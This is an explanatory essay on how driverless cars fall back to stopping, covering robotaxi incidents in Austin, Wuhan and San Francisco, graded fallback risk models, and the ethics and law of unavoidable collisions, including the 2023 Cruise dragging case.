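Safe mode works when doing nothing leaves the spacecraft in a stable situation. Mission engineers know years ahead when that won't be true, and they can disable safe mode for those hours. For a car, stopping is unsafe many times a day, at times engineers can't know in advance. But many of these moments happen at fixed places, such as railway crossings, tram tracks and fire-station exits, and engineers can mark these on a map so that the car doesn't stop there.

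### A survey of stops that caused trouble

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects eleven incidents from press reports, a legislative hearing and public records. It sorts the incidents by the part of the driving system that seemed to have failed: perception, planning (which chooses a path) or control (which carries it out).

| Part that failed | Incidents with this label | Example |
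|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines |
| Planning | 6 | Several cars pulled over in severe weather in Austin, Texas, and partly blocked traffic |
| Control | 7 | About ten cars stopped together in traffic lanes in San Francisco's North Beach |

The numbers add up to 18 because seven incidents have two labels. Tandon and colleagues had to infer the causes from outside, so the labels are uncertain. Cruise attributed the 2023 stoppage of its cars in North Beach to a mobile network overloaded by a music festival, but the classification has no category for a lost connection.

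Five of the eleven incidents come from a single hearing in California in 2024. Tandon and colleagues don't describe how they searched for cases, and they acknowledge that the collection is small and incomplete. Some of the cases aren't failed stops, such as one in which a car drove away from police officers and another in which a delivery robot blocked a fire engine. The collection can illustrate how stopping fails, but it can't show how often, because it doesn't count the stops that caused no trouble.

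Tandon and colleagues want cars to follow directions from people at the scene. They cite a neural network that correctly recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. Those tests took place under controlled conditions, and it isn't clear how well the network would work in smoke or bad weather, or when an officer is partly hidden. A car that obeyed gestures would also have to determine whether the person making them had authority to direct traffic.

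### Robotaxis in the way of emergency crews

At about 2 am on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar in Austin. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) cites reports of three deaths and more than a dozen injuries. A Waymo car stood across the road, blocking an ambulance on its way to the scene. According to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the car inched forward but did not clear the way until a police officer got in and drove it off.

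The head of the local ambulance service said that crews reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the obstruction affected any patient. Tandon and colleagues present the incident as a fallback stop that went wrong, but Waymo says the car immediately began a U-turn to get out of the way. If so, the car wasn't in a minimal risk condition, and the failure was that it manoeuvred too slowly in a place where seconds mattered.

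Emergency crews have had to move other robotaxis too. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, describes police video of a deputy constable driving an empty Waymo car out of the way after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. During the severe weather in Austin, an officer had to deal with a car that had pulled over in a bad place. A car that a stranger can move quickly does less harm when it stops in the wrong place, but whoever moves it has to leave other work.

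EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new state rules will require operators to have a licence and an emergency-response plan. On 8 July NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. The agency had documented cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, driving into active emergency scenes, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases", called the failures a "functional insufficiency" and threatened enforcement.

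The letter gives neither the number of incidents nor how often human drivers obstruct emergency crews. It also covers two opposite errors. A car that blocks an ambulance needs to move, while a car heading into an emergency scene needs to stop or turn away sooner. Simply making cars stop more or less readily would reduce one error but could increase the other.

### The Wuhan stoppage

At about 9 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began to receive reports of robotaxis stopping in the road. More than 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026), some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system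 failure', police say* cites local reports that some people were trapped for nearly two hours.

Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, claims that several vehicles ran into the stationary cars from behind. It also claims that losing contact with Baidu's servers triggered the cars' minimal-risk response, but neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause.

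If the commentary is right, every car did what its designers intended. One car that stops when it loses its connection may be a reasonable risk, but a hundred cars can obstruct a city. Suppose that an ambulance has to pass through 20 of a district's 1,000 street blocks. A single car that stops on a random block has a 2% chance of being on the ambulance's route. If 100 cars stop on random blocks, the chance that at least one of them is on the route is

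$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

An ambulance may be able to squeeze past a stopped car or take another street, but other stopped cars may be blocking that street too. The risk from each stopped car therefore depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing, as it did in the San Francisco blackout.

China responded by suspending new robotaxi licences in April, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). It resumed issuing them after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that some Wuhan residents could order Apollo Go cars again in August, mainly in the suburbs. A draft national standard would require a car to respond safely by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance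 fails, according to the 凤凰网 commentary.

### Getting a stopped car moving again

Most research on fallback manoeuvres covers only what happens until the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin ask what should happen next, focusing on privately owned cars. They list nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop, in three groups: failures during normal operation, the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), and events that the designers didn't consider. A remote operator then has to decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or "limp" to a better place with reduced capabilities.

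| Where the car stopped | After a fault | After reaching the ODD limit or meeting something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Check whether it can limp to the hard shoulder | Check immediately whether it can continue |
| Motorway hard shoulder | Rejoin traffic if the fault allows, otherwise stay or limp to an exit | Stay, rejoin traffic once conditions allow, or limp to an exit |
| Lane of a city or country road | Move aside, unless moving is riskier than staying | Move aside slowly, unless that is too risky outside the ODD |
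| Side of a city or country road | Stay until someone can collect it, or rejoin traffic once the fault is fixed | Stay, or rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

Moving a stopped car can make things worse. The connection may fail halfway, a faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have got used to the car standing still may not expect it to set off. Rejoining motorway traffic from a standstill is dangerous even for a car with no faults. European Union rules allow a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin point out that the rules don't cover a car whose fault can't be fixed on the spot.

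They drew "scenario trees" for five of the causes to explore what an operator might face. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until every branch reaches an outcome. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside its own design limits. Many branches ended with the car returning to traffic temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective driving system.

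The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, and the branches have no probabilities. The trees can help designers find situations they have overlooked, but not decide which option is safest. Kröger and Brettin also conclude that an operator may sometimes have only unacceptable options. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive on a road if its fallback would leave it somewhere unacceptable, even if it can handle the road when nothing goes wrong.

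### Remote driving only where the car can stop by itself

Brettin and colleagues apply a similar rule to remote operation. Suppose an automated car reaches roadworks its software can't handle, and a remote driver takes over. If the connection fails halfway, the driver can no longer steer, and the software is outside the conditions it was designed for. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

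Under one proposal, a human should drive or assist a car remotely only where the car can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. A dedicated program could perform the manoeuvre, but it would have to take account of the surroundings, so straight-line braking wouldn't qualify.

In one example, a car's automated driving system can handle a motorway in dry weather but not in rain. A remote operator can drive it in rain because the stopping program also works in rain. The operator may not drive it in snow, however good the connection is, because nothing on board can then stop the car safely. Regulators might therefore allow the car on that motorway in summer but not in winter.

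The rule removes much of the appeal of remote driving, which developers often present as a way to handle whatever the software can't. Brettin and colleagues accept that a car with such a stopping program would in effect be a level 4 vehicle, and remote driving is supposed to avoid the difficulty of building one. They argue for the design without a road test. One of them works for Vay, which operates remotely driven cars.

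### Crash rates and what they leave out

A blocked lane usually does much less harm than a crash. Suppose that stopping prevents one serious crash in every 1,000 surprises, and that each stop delays 50 people by two minutes. Preventing one crash then takes 100,000 minutes of delay, or about 1,700 hours. At 20 dollars an hour, that delay costs about 33,000 dollars, while official estimates of the cost of a serious injury can exceed a million. Ordinary congestion is therefore a weak objection to stopping. But the benefit would disappear if one stop in 1,000 caused an equally serious crash.

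Waymo has the largest driverless fleet in the United States. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at the company found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers over 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres). The count should include any crash in which another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo car and seriously injured someone, so the result is good evidence that the cars' frequent stops on city streets don't cause many serious collisions.

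But the comparison covered surface streets, so it can't show whether stopping in a motorway lane is safe. It also covered too few miles to compare deaths, since human drivers in the United States would average fewer than one fatal crash over that distance. If a stopped car delayed an ambulance and the patient died in hospital, the comparison would miss the death because there was no crash. A good average over millions of ordinary miles is also little evidence of what happens on a rare night when a whole fleet stops.

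The figures also compare complete driving systems with humans, not one fallback with another. Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers because they don't speed or get drunk, and choosing better places to stop could still make them safer than they are now. Testing that would require comparing similar surprises in which some cars stopped in their lane and others drove to a better place.

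### What a graded fallback would need to know

A car could choose between stopping in its lane, pulling onto the shoulder and continuing slowly to an exit. The total risk $R$ of each option is roughly

$$R = M + hT + L$$

where $M$ is the risk of getting to the place, $h$ is the risk for each minute the car stays there, $T$ is the number of minutes, and $L$ is the risk of leaving again. The next table uses invented figures for a motorway, in chances per million of a serious crash.

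| Option | $M$ | $h$ | $L$ | Total for 1 minute | Total for 10 minutes | Total for 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 210 | 1,210 |
| Pull onto the hard shoulder | 40 | 1 | 20 | 61 | 70 | 120 |
| Continue slowly to an exit and park | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 101 | 102 | 107 |

With these figures, stopping in the lane is best only if the car will move again within about two and a half minutes. The shoulder is best for stops of up to about 45 minutes, and the exit is best for longer ones. The car therefore needs an estimate of how long it will be stationary, which depends on how busy the helpers are and whether they can fix the problem remotely. If it estimates a wait of seconds but the answer takes an hour, it will stop in the lane when it should have taken the exit.

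The car also needs to know what has gone wrong, because a blinded camera makes pulling over more dangerous and a closed road ahead doesn't. If every value of $M$ is ten times higher, stopping in the lane becomes the best choice for a ten-minute stop, with a total of 255 against 430 for the shoulder. But the car must estimate $M$ with the model it has just found reason to doubt. Engineers can reduce this problem by calculating $h$ for each stretch of road in advance, and the car can keep track of the nearest good stopping place while everything is still working.

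The formula counts only crashes, so the car would also need to detect an approaching ambulance and be able to move aside for it after stopping. Finally, it would need to know whether other cars in the fleet are stopping too, because $h$ and $T$ both rise when they do. The company could normally send that information, but not if the fault has cut the connection. Each car would need a rule set in advance for that case, such as clearing the traffic lane whenever it can still drive safely.

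## The test case of a collision that cannot be avoided

A car can choose between places to stop only if it has time to reach one. When a collision is unavoidable, the car can change only how severe the impact is or whom it hits.

### Less than a second to act

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, when a woman steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. At a constant speed the car would reach her in 10 ÷ 13.9 = 0.72 seconds. Suppose also that it needs 0.2 seconds to detect her and apply the brakes, which then slow it by 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on dry tarmac. It covers 2.8 metres before it starts to slow and has 7.2 metres left, so its speed when it hits her is

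$$v = \sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 7.2} \approx 8.8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 32 kilometres an hour. Any further delay makes the impact worse.

| Time before braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 21 km/h |
| 0.2 seconds | 32 km/h |
| 0.3 seconds | 36 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 43 km/h |
| 0.72 seconds or more | 50 km/h |

This time is too short for a handover. Drivers in takeover studies needed 2.7 seconds on average, and by then this car would be more than 27 metres past the point of impact. If the car asked a remote helper instead, the signal's round trip would take about 0.3 seconds, leaving the helper 0.4 seconds to look, understand and answer. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that a takeover request moments before a collision serves no purpose, so even a level 3 vehicle has to make the decision itself.

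The car has no time to revise its model either, but it doesn't need to, because a catch-all category such as "unknown obstacle" is enough to trigger the brakes.

Braking in the lane is therefore the closest option to halting. The car needs almost 15 metres to stop, so it will still hit her, but hitting her at 32 kilometres an hour instead of 50 removes about 60% of the energy of the impact.

At 40 kilometres an hour, the same car would have stopped a few centimetres short of her. Whether a collision is unavoidable therefore depends on what the car did earlier. Planning for a "ghost" road user behind anything that blocks the view, as Jha and colleagues propose, would do more to protect this woman than any policy for the last 0.72 seconds.

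### Brake or swerve

The car could also steer. If it can accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared, it moves about 0.8 metres in the half-second that remains after the initial delay. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move about 1.2 metres to clear a person in the middle of its path, so it would still hit her unless she were nearer the edge. Tyres have limited grip, and a car that uses most of it to steer can't brake hard at the same time. If the swerve fails, the car may therefore hit her at close to 50 kilometres an hour.

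According to Hölzer, UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, permits a swerve only if it is at least as safe for the vehicle's occupants and other road users as braking. The swerve must also not cause a collision with anyone in the vehicle's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than its driver can manage.

Hölzer wants braking to be the default in every crash scenario until cars can reliably estimate the risks of swerving. Other road users may react unpredictably to a swerve, and the car may not have detected all of them. A car that leaves the road may also roll over, lose its grip or hit an obstacle. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, although he wrote the article as a doctoral student. A braking rule would be convenient for a manufacturer because it is simple to build and defend. His argument is still sound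 where the car has little information about the space beside it.

The main objection to braking in the lane is that it may injure someone whom a swerve would have spared. How serious this is depends on what the car knows, as some invented figures show. Let harm run from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for hitting a person at 32 kilometres an hour and 0.8 for hitting one at 50. The woman is now near the edge of the car's path, so a swerve misses her four times in five. The object ahead is a person with probability $p$, and the swerve hits somebody in the next lane with probability $q$. The expected harm is then

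$$\text{brake: } 0.3p \qquad\qquad \text{swerve: } 0.2 \times 0.8p + 0.8q$$

| Chance that the object ahead is a person | Chance of hitting someone in the next lane | Expected harm from braking | Expected harm from swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.32 |

When the car is certain that a person is ahead and the next lane is clear, swerving halves the expected harm compared with braking. Swerving stops being better once the chance of hitting someone in the next lane passes 17.5%. Doubt about the object ahead also favours braking, because the object might be a bag, while the risk to people in the next lane stays the same. A car that has just failed to predict one person should be less confident that the next lane is empty.

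Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, show how a car could calculate such figures for positions and speeds that vary continuously. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision:

$$R = \int_{\text{collisions}} s(\theta, v_e, v_o)\,p(z)\,dz$$

Here $z$ is a possible combination of position, heading and speed for the other vehicle, and $p(z)$ is the probability the car assigns to that combination. The severity $s$ depends on the angle $\theta$ between the vehicles and on their speeds, $v_e$ and $v_o$. To make the sum fast enough to compute while driving, the method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and gives each pair of circles its own severity, so that a hit to a door can count as more severe than a hit to a bumper. The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicles, so the method overestimates the chance of a collision. Greater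 uncertainty spreads $p(z)$ over a wider area, so even a near miss carries some risk and the car leaves more room.

### Minimising expected harm

A car that always picked the lower figure in each row of the last table would minimise expected harm. The best argument for this policy is that, if the estimates are right, no other policy does less harm on average. The policy also treats both braking and swerving as actions that need justifying. Geisslinger and his co-authors argued in 2021 that this approach suits a car better than a runaway trolley. The trolley is already on a track, so leaving it there looks like doing nothing, whereas a car's planning software calculates every path it might take, including the one straight ahead.

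The policy's weakness is that it depends on the car's estimates. In the third row, braking comes out better by 0.01, and nobody can estimate how severe an injury will be that accurately within a fifth of a second, so a small sensor error would determine who gets hurt.

Even perfect estimates could produce unfair choices. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider would probably suffer less, so the car would steer towards him every time and penalise him for being careful.

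### Sharing risk by a fairness rule

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that accounts for both the amount of risk and how it is distributed. The planner applies to all driving and treats an unavoidable collision as an extreme case of the choices a car makes whenever it overtakes a cyclist.

At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends mainly on how much the collision would change each person's speed:

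$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

where $m_1$ is the mass of the person or vehicle in question, $m_2$ is the mass of the other, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast one is moving relative to the other, which depends on both speeds and on the angle between their directions of travel. If a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a stationary pedestrian weighing 75 kilograms at 50 kilometres an hour, her speed changes by about 48 kilometres an hour and the car's by about 2. A formula fitted to American crash data then converts this change, together with the part of the vehicle that is hit, into a number between 0 and 1. It has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, but it ignores age, sex and every other personal characteristic.

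The planner next sorts the paths by whether they keep risk below a maximum acceptable level. It may exceed that level only if every available path does. In ordinary driving it balances risk against comfort and progress, but when no acceptable path remains it considers only risk. The cost of the risk on a path is

$$\text{cost} = w_1 A + w_2 D + w_3 H - w_1 S$$

where each $w$ is a weight that somebody has to choose.

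| Term | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | The average risk across all road users | The lowest total risk |
| $D$ | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users | Equal risks |
| $H$ | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however improbable | Protecting whoever would be worst off |
| $S$ | The risk to people who are responsible for the danger, multiplied by their share of responsibility | Protecting people who did not cause the danger |

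Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05, and another gives them 0.03 and 0.035. The second path has a higher total risk, but its risks are much closer together. With equal weights, the first two terms add up to 0.07 for the first path and about 0.04 for the second, so the planner chooses the second if the other terms are the same.

The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk, but never to zero. The risk to a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally would count for less than the risk to one on a crossing, and drivers of heavy vehicles carry some responsibility simply because their vehicles are dangerous to others. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the car can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

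Geisslinger and colleagues ran the fair planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, along with a selfish version, which minimised only the risk to its own occupants, and a standard version, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks recorded for each group, the fair planner gave other road users much lower risks than the selfish one, with the largest benefit for pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to its own occupants was similar. In the collisions themselves, however, harm to other road users was about the same under the fair and selfish versions, which they attribute to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

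Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that in certain situations the principles directly oppose each other. The equality term shows how this can happen. Suppose the planner compares the first path above, with risks of 0.01 and 0.05, with one that gives both people a risk of 0.05. The new path is five times as dangerous for the passenger and no safer for the cyclist. With equal weights, though, it scores 0.05 and the original scores 0.07, and the planner selects the path with the lower score. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their simulations. With two people, designers can prevent this result by giving equality less than half the weight of total risk, but then the planner does less to equalise risks.

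The term for the worst possible harm causes a different conflict. A planner using only this term would choose a one-in-ten chance of a moderate injury over a one-in-a-million chance of a severe one. The weights make the moral choice explicit, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave their final values and the maximum acceptable risk to public debate.

### Risk from other people's point of view

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the same planner for using only the information available to the car. When an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, the planner has the car's exact intended path, but the other driver doesn't. A manoeuvre may therefore be low-risk from the car's perspective but high-risk from the other driver's. A collision may also do far more harm to one side than to the other.

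One study tested a planner that could minimise its own risk ("egoistic"), the risk from other road users' perspectives ("altruistic"), or the average of the two ("collective"). It drove through 683 simulated junctions, merges and stretches of motorway, with other road users' uncertainty about the car set to low, moderate or high.

The collective setting reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22% compared with the egoistic setting, and increased the car's own risk by 7% to 9%. Total risk was equal or lower at every level of uncertainty. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others better than the collective setting did.

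The car also changed its behaviour depending on how well other drivers could predict it. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, but slowed and took a wider gap behind them when their uncertainty was moderate or high. This is a reason for a car to avoid sudden manoeuvres when something unexpected happens, because other drivers can predict a car that brakes in its lane more easily than one that swerves.

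However, the experimenters set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, and most of the scenarios were ordinary manoeuvres. The results therefore support sharing risk in everyday driving, where the car has time to choose a gap, more than they support any particular choice in the last second before an impact.

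### Rules fixed in advance

Lawmakers could also set rules beforehand for what a car may do. The best argument for this is that the public can debate the rules and engineers can test them, so a manufacturer doesn't make life-or-death choices in private. The main objection is that no set of rules covers every collision. Germany has gone furthest with this approach, and both points apply to its rules.

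The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gave human life priority over animals and property. In Rule 8 it held that the decision in a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one human life and another, depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

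The Commission's members could not agree on how these parts of Rule 9 fit together. They refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. But if several people were already in imminent danger, some members thought a car might be allowed to choose the path that would injure the fewest of them.

The 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act turned part of this into law. A vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets these requirements:

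- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance and gives the highest priority to protecting human life.
- If harm to one human life or another is unavoidable, it applies no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

A 2022 decree added that a car must not put the protection of its occupants above that of people outside it. Lawyers nicknamed this the "Mercedes rule" because it followed a Mercedes representative's remark that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

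The Act leaves out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it doesn't require a car to save the larger group either. If a car can't stop and must hit either five people or one, the general duty to reduce harm may favor hitting the one, but the Act doesn't settle the question, so the manufacturer has to. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles prohibit weighting people by personal characteristics and require manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account, but they also leave open whether a car should hit the smaller group.

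There is a good argument for requiring cars to protect the larger group. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five, and each of the six is equally likely to be the one alone. Before they know who that will be, each faces a one-in-six chance of being hit if the car always spares the five, a one-in-two chance if it chooses at random, and a five-in-six chance if it always hits the five. All six should therefore prefer the first rule. But real road users aren't equally likely to be alone. Somebody who cycles to work alone will nearly always be the one, so the rule puts her at greater risk than people who travel in groups.

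German constitutional lawyers have mostly rejected such rules because they think weighing lives against each other violates human dignity. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. Shooting down the airliner would certainly have killed its passengers, whereas a traffic rule would affect how likely people are to be injured, and everyone who takes part in traffic accepts some risk.

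A ban on using personal characteristics also can't guarantee equal treatment. As Hölzer points out, smaller people are harder for sensors to detect, and some groups may be rare in the training data. A car that receives no data about age could therefore still brake later for a child than for an adult. Regulators would have to measure such differences and decide how large they may be.

### Whether trolley cases are a useful guide

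Much of the debate about these rules uses examples from philosophy. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who could steer it away from five men and towards one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and compared him with somebody who could save five people only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In a study that Hölzer cites, about 90% of people thought it permissible to throw the switch, but only about 10% to push the man. Thomson's "trolley problem" was how to explain the difference.

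Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend the use of trolley cases in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer reviews. They accept that real accidents don't have fixed, known outcomes. But they think a simplified case isolates the moral question, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause from many others. If a society can't decide whether a car should hit one person or five when the outcome is certain, adding probabilities won't help it decide. Manufacturers will also have to program the car to do something, even if society leaves the question open.

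Hölzer replies that the details trolley cases remove are the ones that determine what a car should do. Designers need to know how to weigh a 10% chance of death against a near-certain broken leg, and they can't learn that from a case with fixed outcomes. Current cars can't reliably identify a person's age or social status, and they can't always count the people in a group. He also notes that Thomson herself later concluded that the bystander should not throw the switch, so even the standard judgement about the simplest case is in dispute.

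Surveys haven't settled whom a self-driving car should spare. The *Moral Machine* experiment collected 40 million online answers to this question, and people tended to favour the young, the law-abiding and the larger group. But they had no option to say that the car should treat everyone equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a smaller study, the share who favoured people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

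The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same study about whether people want cars to save the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks they may have reversed the figures, since the study's supplementary data appear to give 81.6% for equal treatment. If he is right, the strongest evidence of public support for counting lives largely disappears.

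Trolley cases can still help lawmakers decide what a car must not consider, because the ban on weighing people by age or status doesn't depend on probabilities. But they are a poor guide to whether a particular car should swerve, because they set the chance of hitting someone in the next lane at 0 or 100%. In the earlier table, the answer changed when that chance rose from 10% to 20%.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

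The best-known collision of this kind involved no choice between victims. At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars started across the junction.

A woman was walking over the crossing on the far side, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the robotaxi's path and drove away. The robotaxi, travelling at about 19 miles an hour (31 km/h), braked hard but had barely slowed when it hit her.

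The robotaxi stopped, then set off again to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached about 7 miles an hour (11 kilometres an hour) before its final stop. She was still pinned under the car when firefighters arrived, and she survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had detected a collision but had misjudged where the woman was and classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The car was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, before its final stop. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs, but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some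 kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars that November. In its recall report, the company said a defect in its collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. It estimated that, without a repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. New software would have kept the car stationary in the same circumstances. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it accused the company of withholding information about the dragging.

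### Before and after the impact

Halting, asking and revising would each have had different effects at different moments of the crash.

| Moment | Halting | Asking a human | Revising the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman stops in the next lane | Slowing down might have prevented or softened the second impact | Too slow | Unnecessary if the model already included the possibility that a car might hit her |
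| The Nissan throws her into the robotaxi's path | Braking could only reduce the impact | Impossible | Impossible |
| The robotaxi has stopped on top of her | Staying still would have prevented the dragging | A helper could have looked through the side camera | The car needed to correct its belief about where she was |

Before the first impact, the robotaxi had a green light and a clear lane, which the pedestrian had already left. A car considering only its own lane had no reason to brake. But a person standing in front of a moving car is a sign of danger to everyone nearby, and slowing down for a few seconds would have barely delayed the trip. Koopman, the safety expert who commented on the San Francisco blackout, says one lesson of the crash is that automated cars should recognise and respond to nearby accidents.

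Once the Nissan had hit her, the collision policies would all have led to much the same action. Braking in the lane was the simplest option, and a planner that minimised harm or shared risk would probably have braked too, unless it was confident of a clear path around her.

After the unavoidable collision, the robotaxi stopped and had time to wait, so everything that happened next was avoidable. Engineers had chosen the pull-over in advance as a minimal risk manoeuvre, and it did harm because it relied on a world model that had just failed. The case also shows that the safest place to stop depends on what the car has hit as well as on the traffic.

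The car should have moved only if it was almost certain that nobody was underneath. The invented motorway figures in the previous section gave a stopped car a risk of 20 in a million for each minute in a traffic lane, so waiting ten minutes for help would carry a risk of 200 in a million, or one in 5,000. Pulling over on a motorway would be worthwhile only if the chance of seriously injuring someone under the car was lower than that. Traffic on a city street is slower, which makes waiting less dangerous, so the chance would have to be lower still. A car that has just hit something, and can no longer find a pedestrian it was tracking a moment earlier, can't be that certain.

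A remote helper would have had a good chance of preventing the dragging, but only if the car had waited for an answer and the helper had checked the right camera. A helper who saw only a report of a side impact might have approved the pull-over. The car could also have prevented the dragging by updating its beliefs, without any new kind of object or rule. The woman had been in front of the car, and after an impact she disappeared from its model. Since people don't vanish, the car should have sharply raised its probability that she was underneath.

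Cruise's remedy was a narrower rule about when to stay still. A rule to stay still after every collision would be simpler, but it would leave a car on a railway crossing or beside a burning vehicle. There, the car may have to move before anyone can check underneath it, and it must again rely only on its own model.
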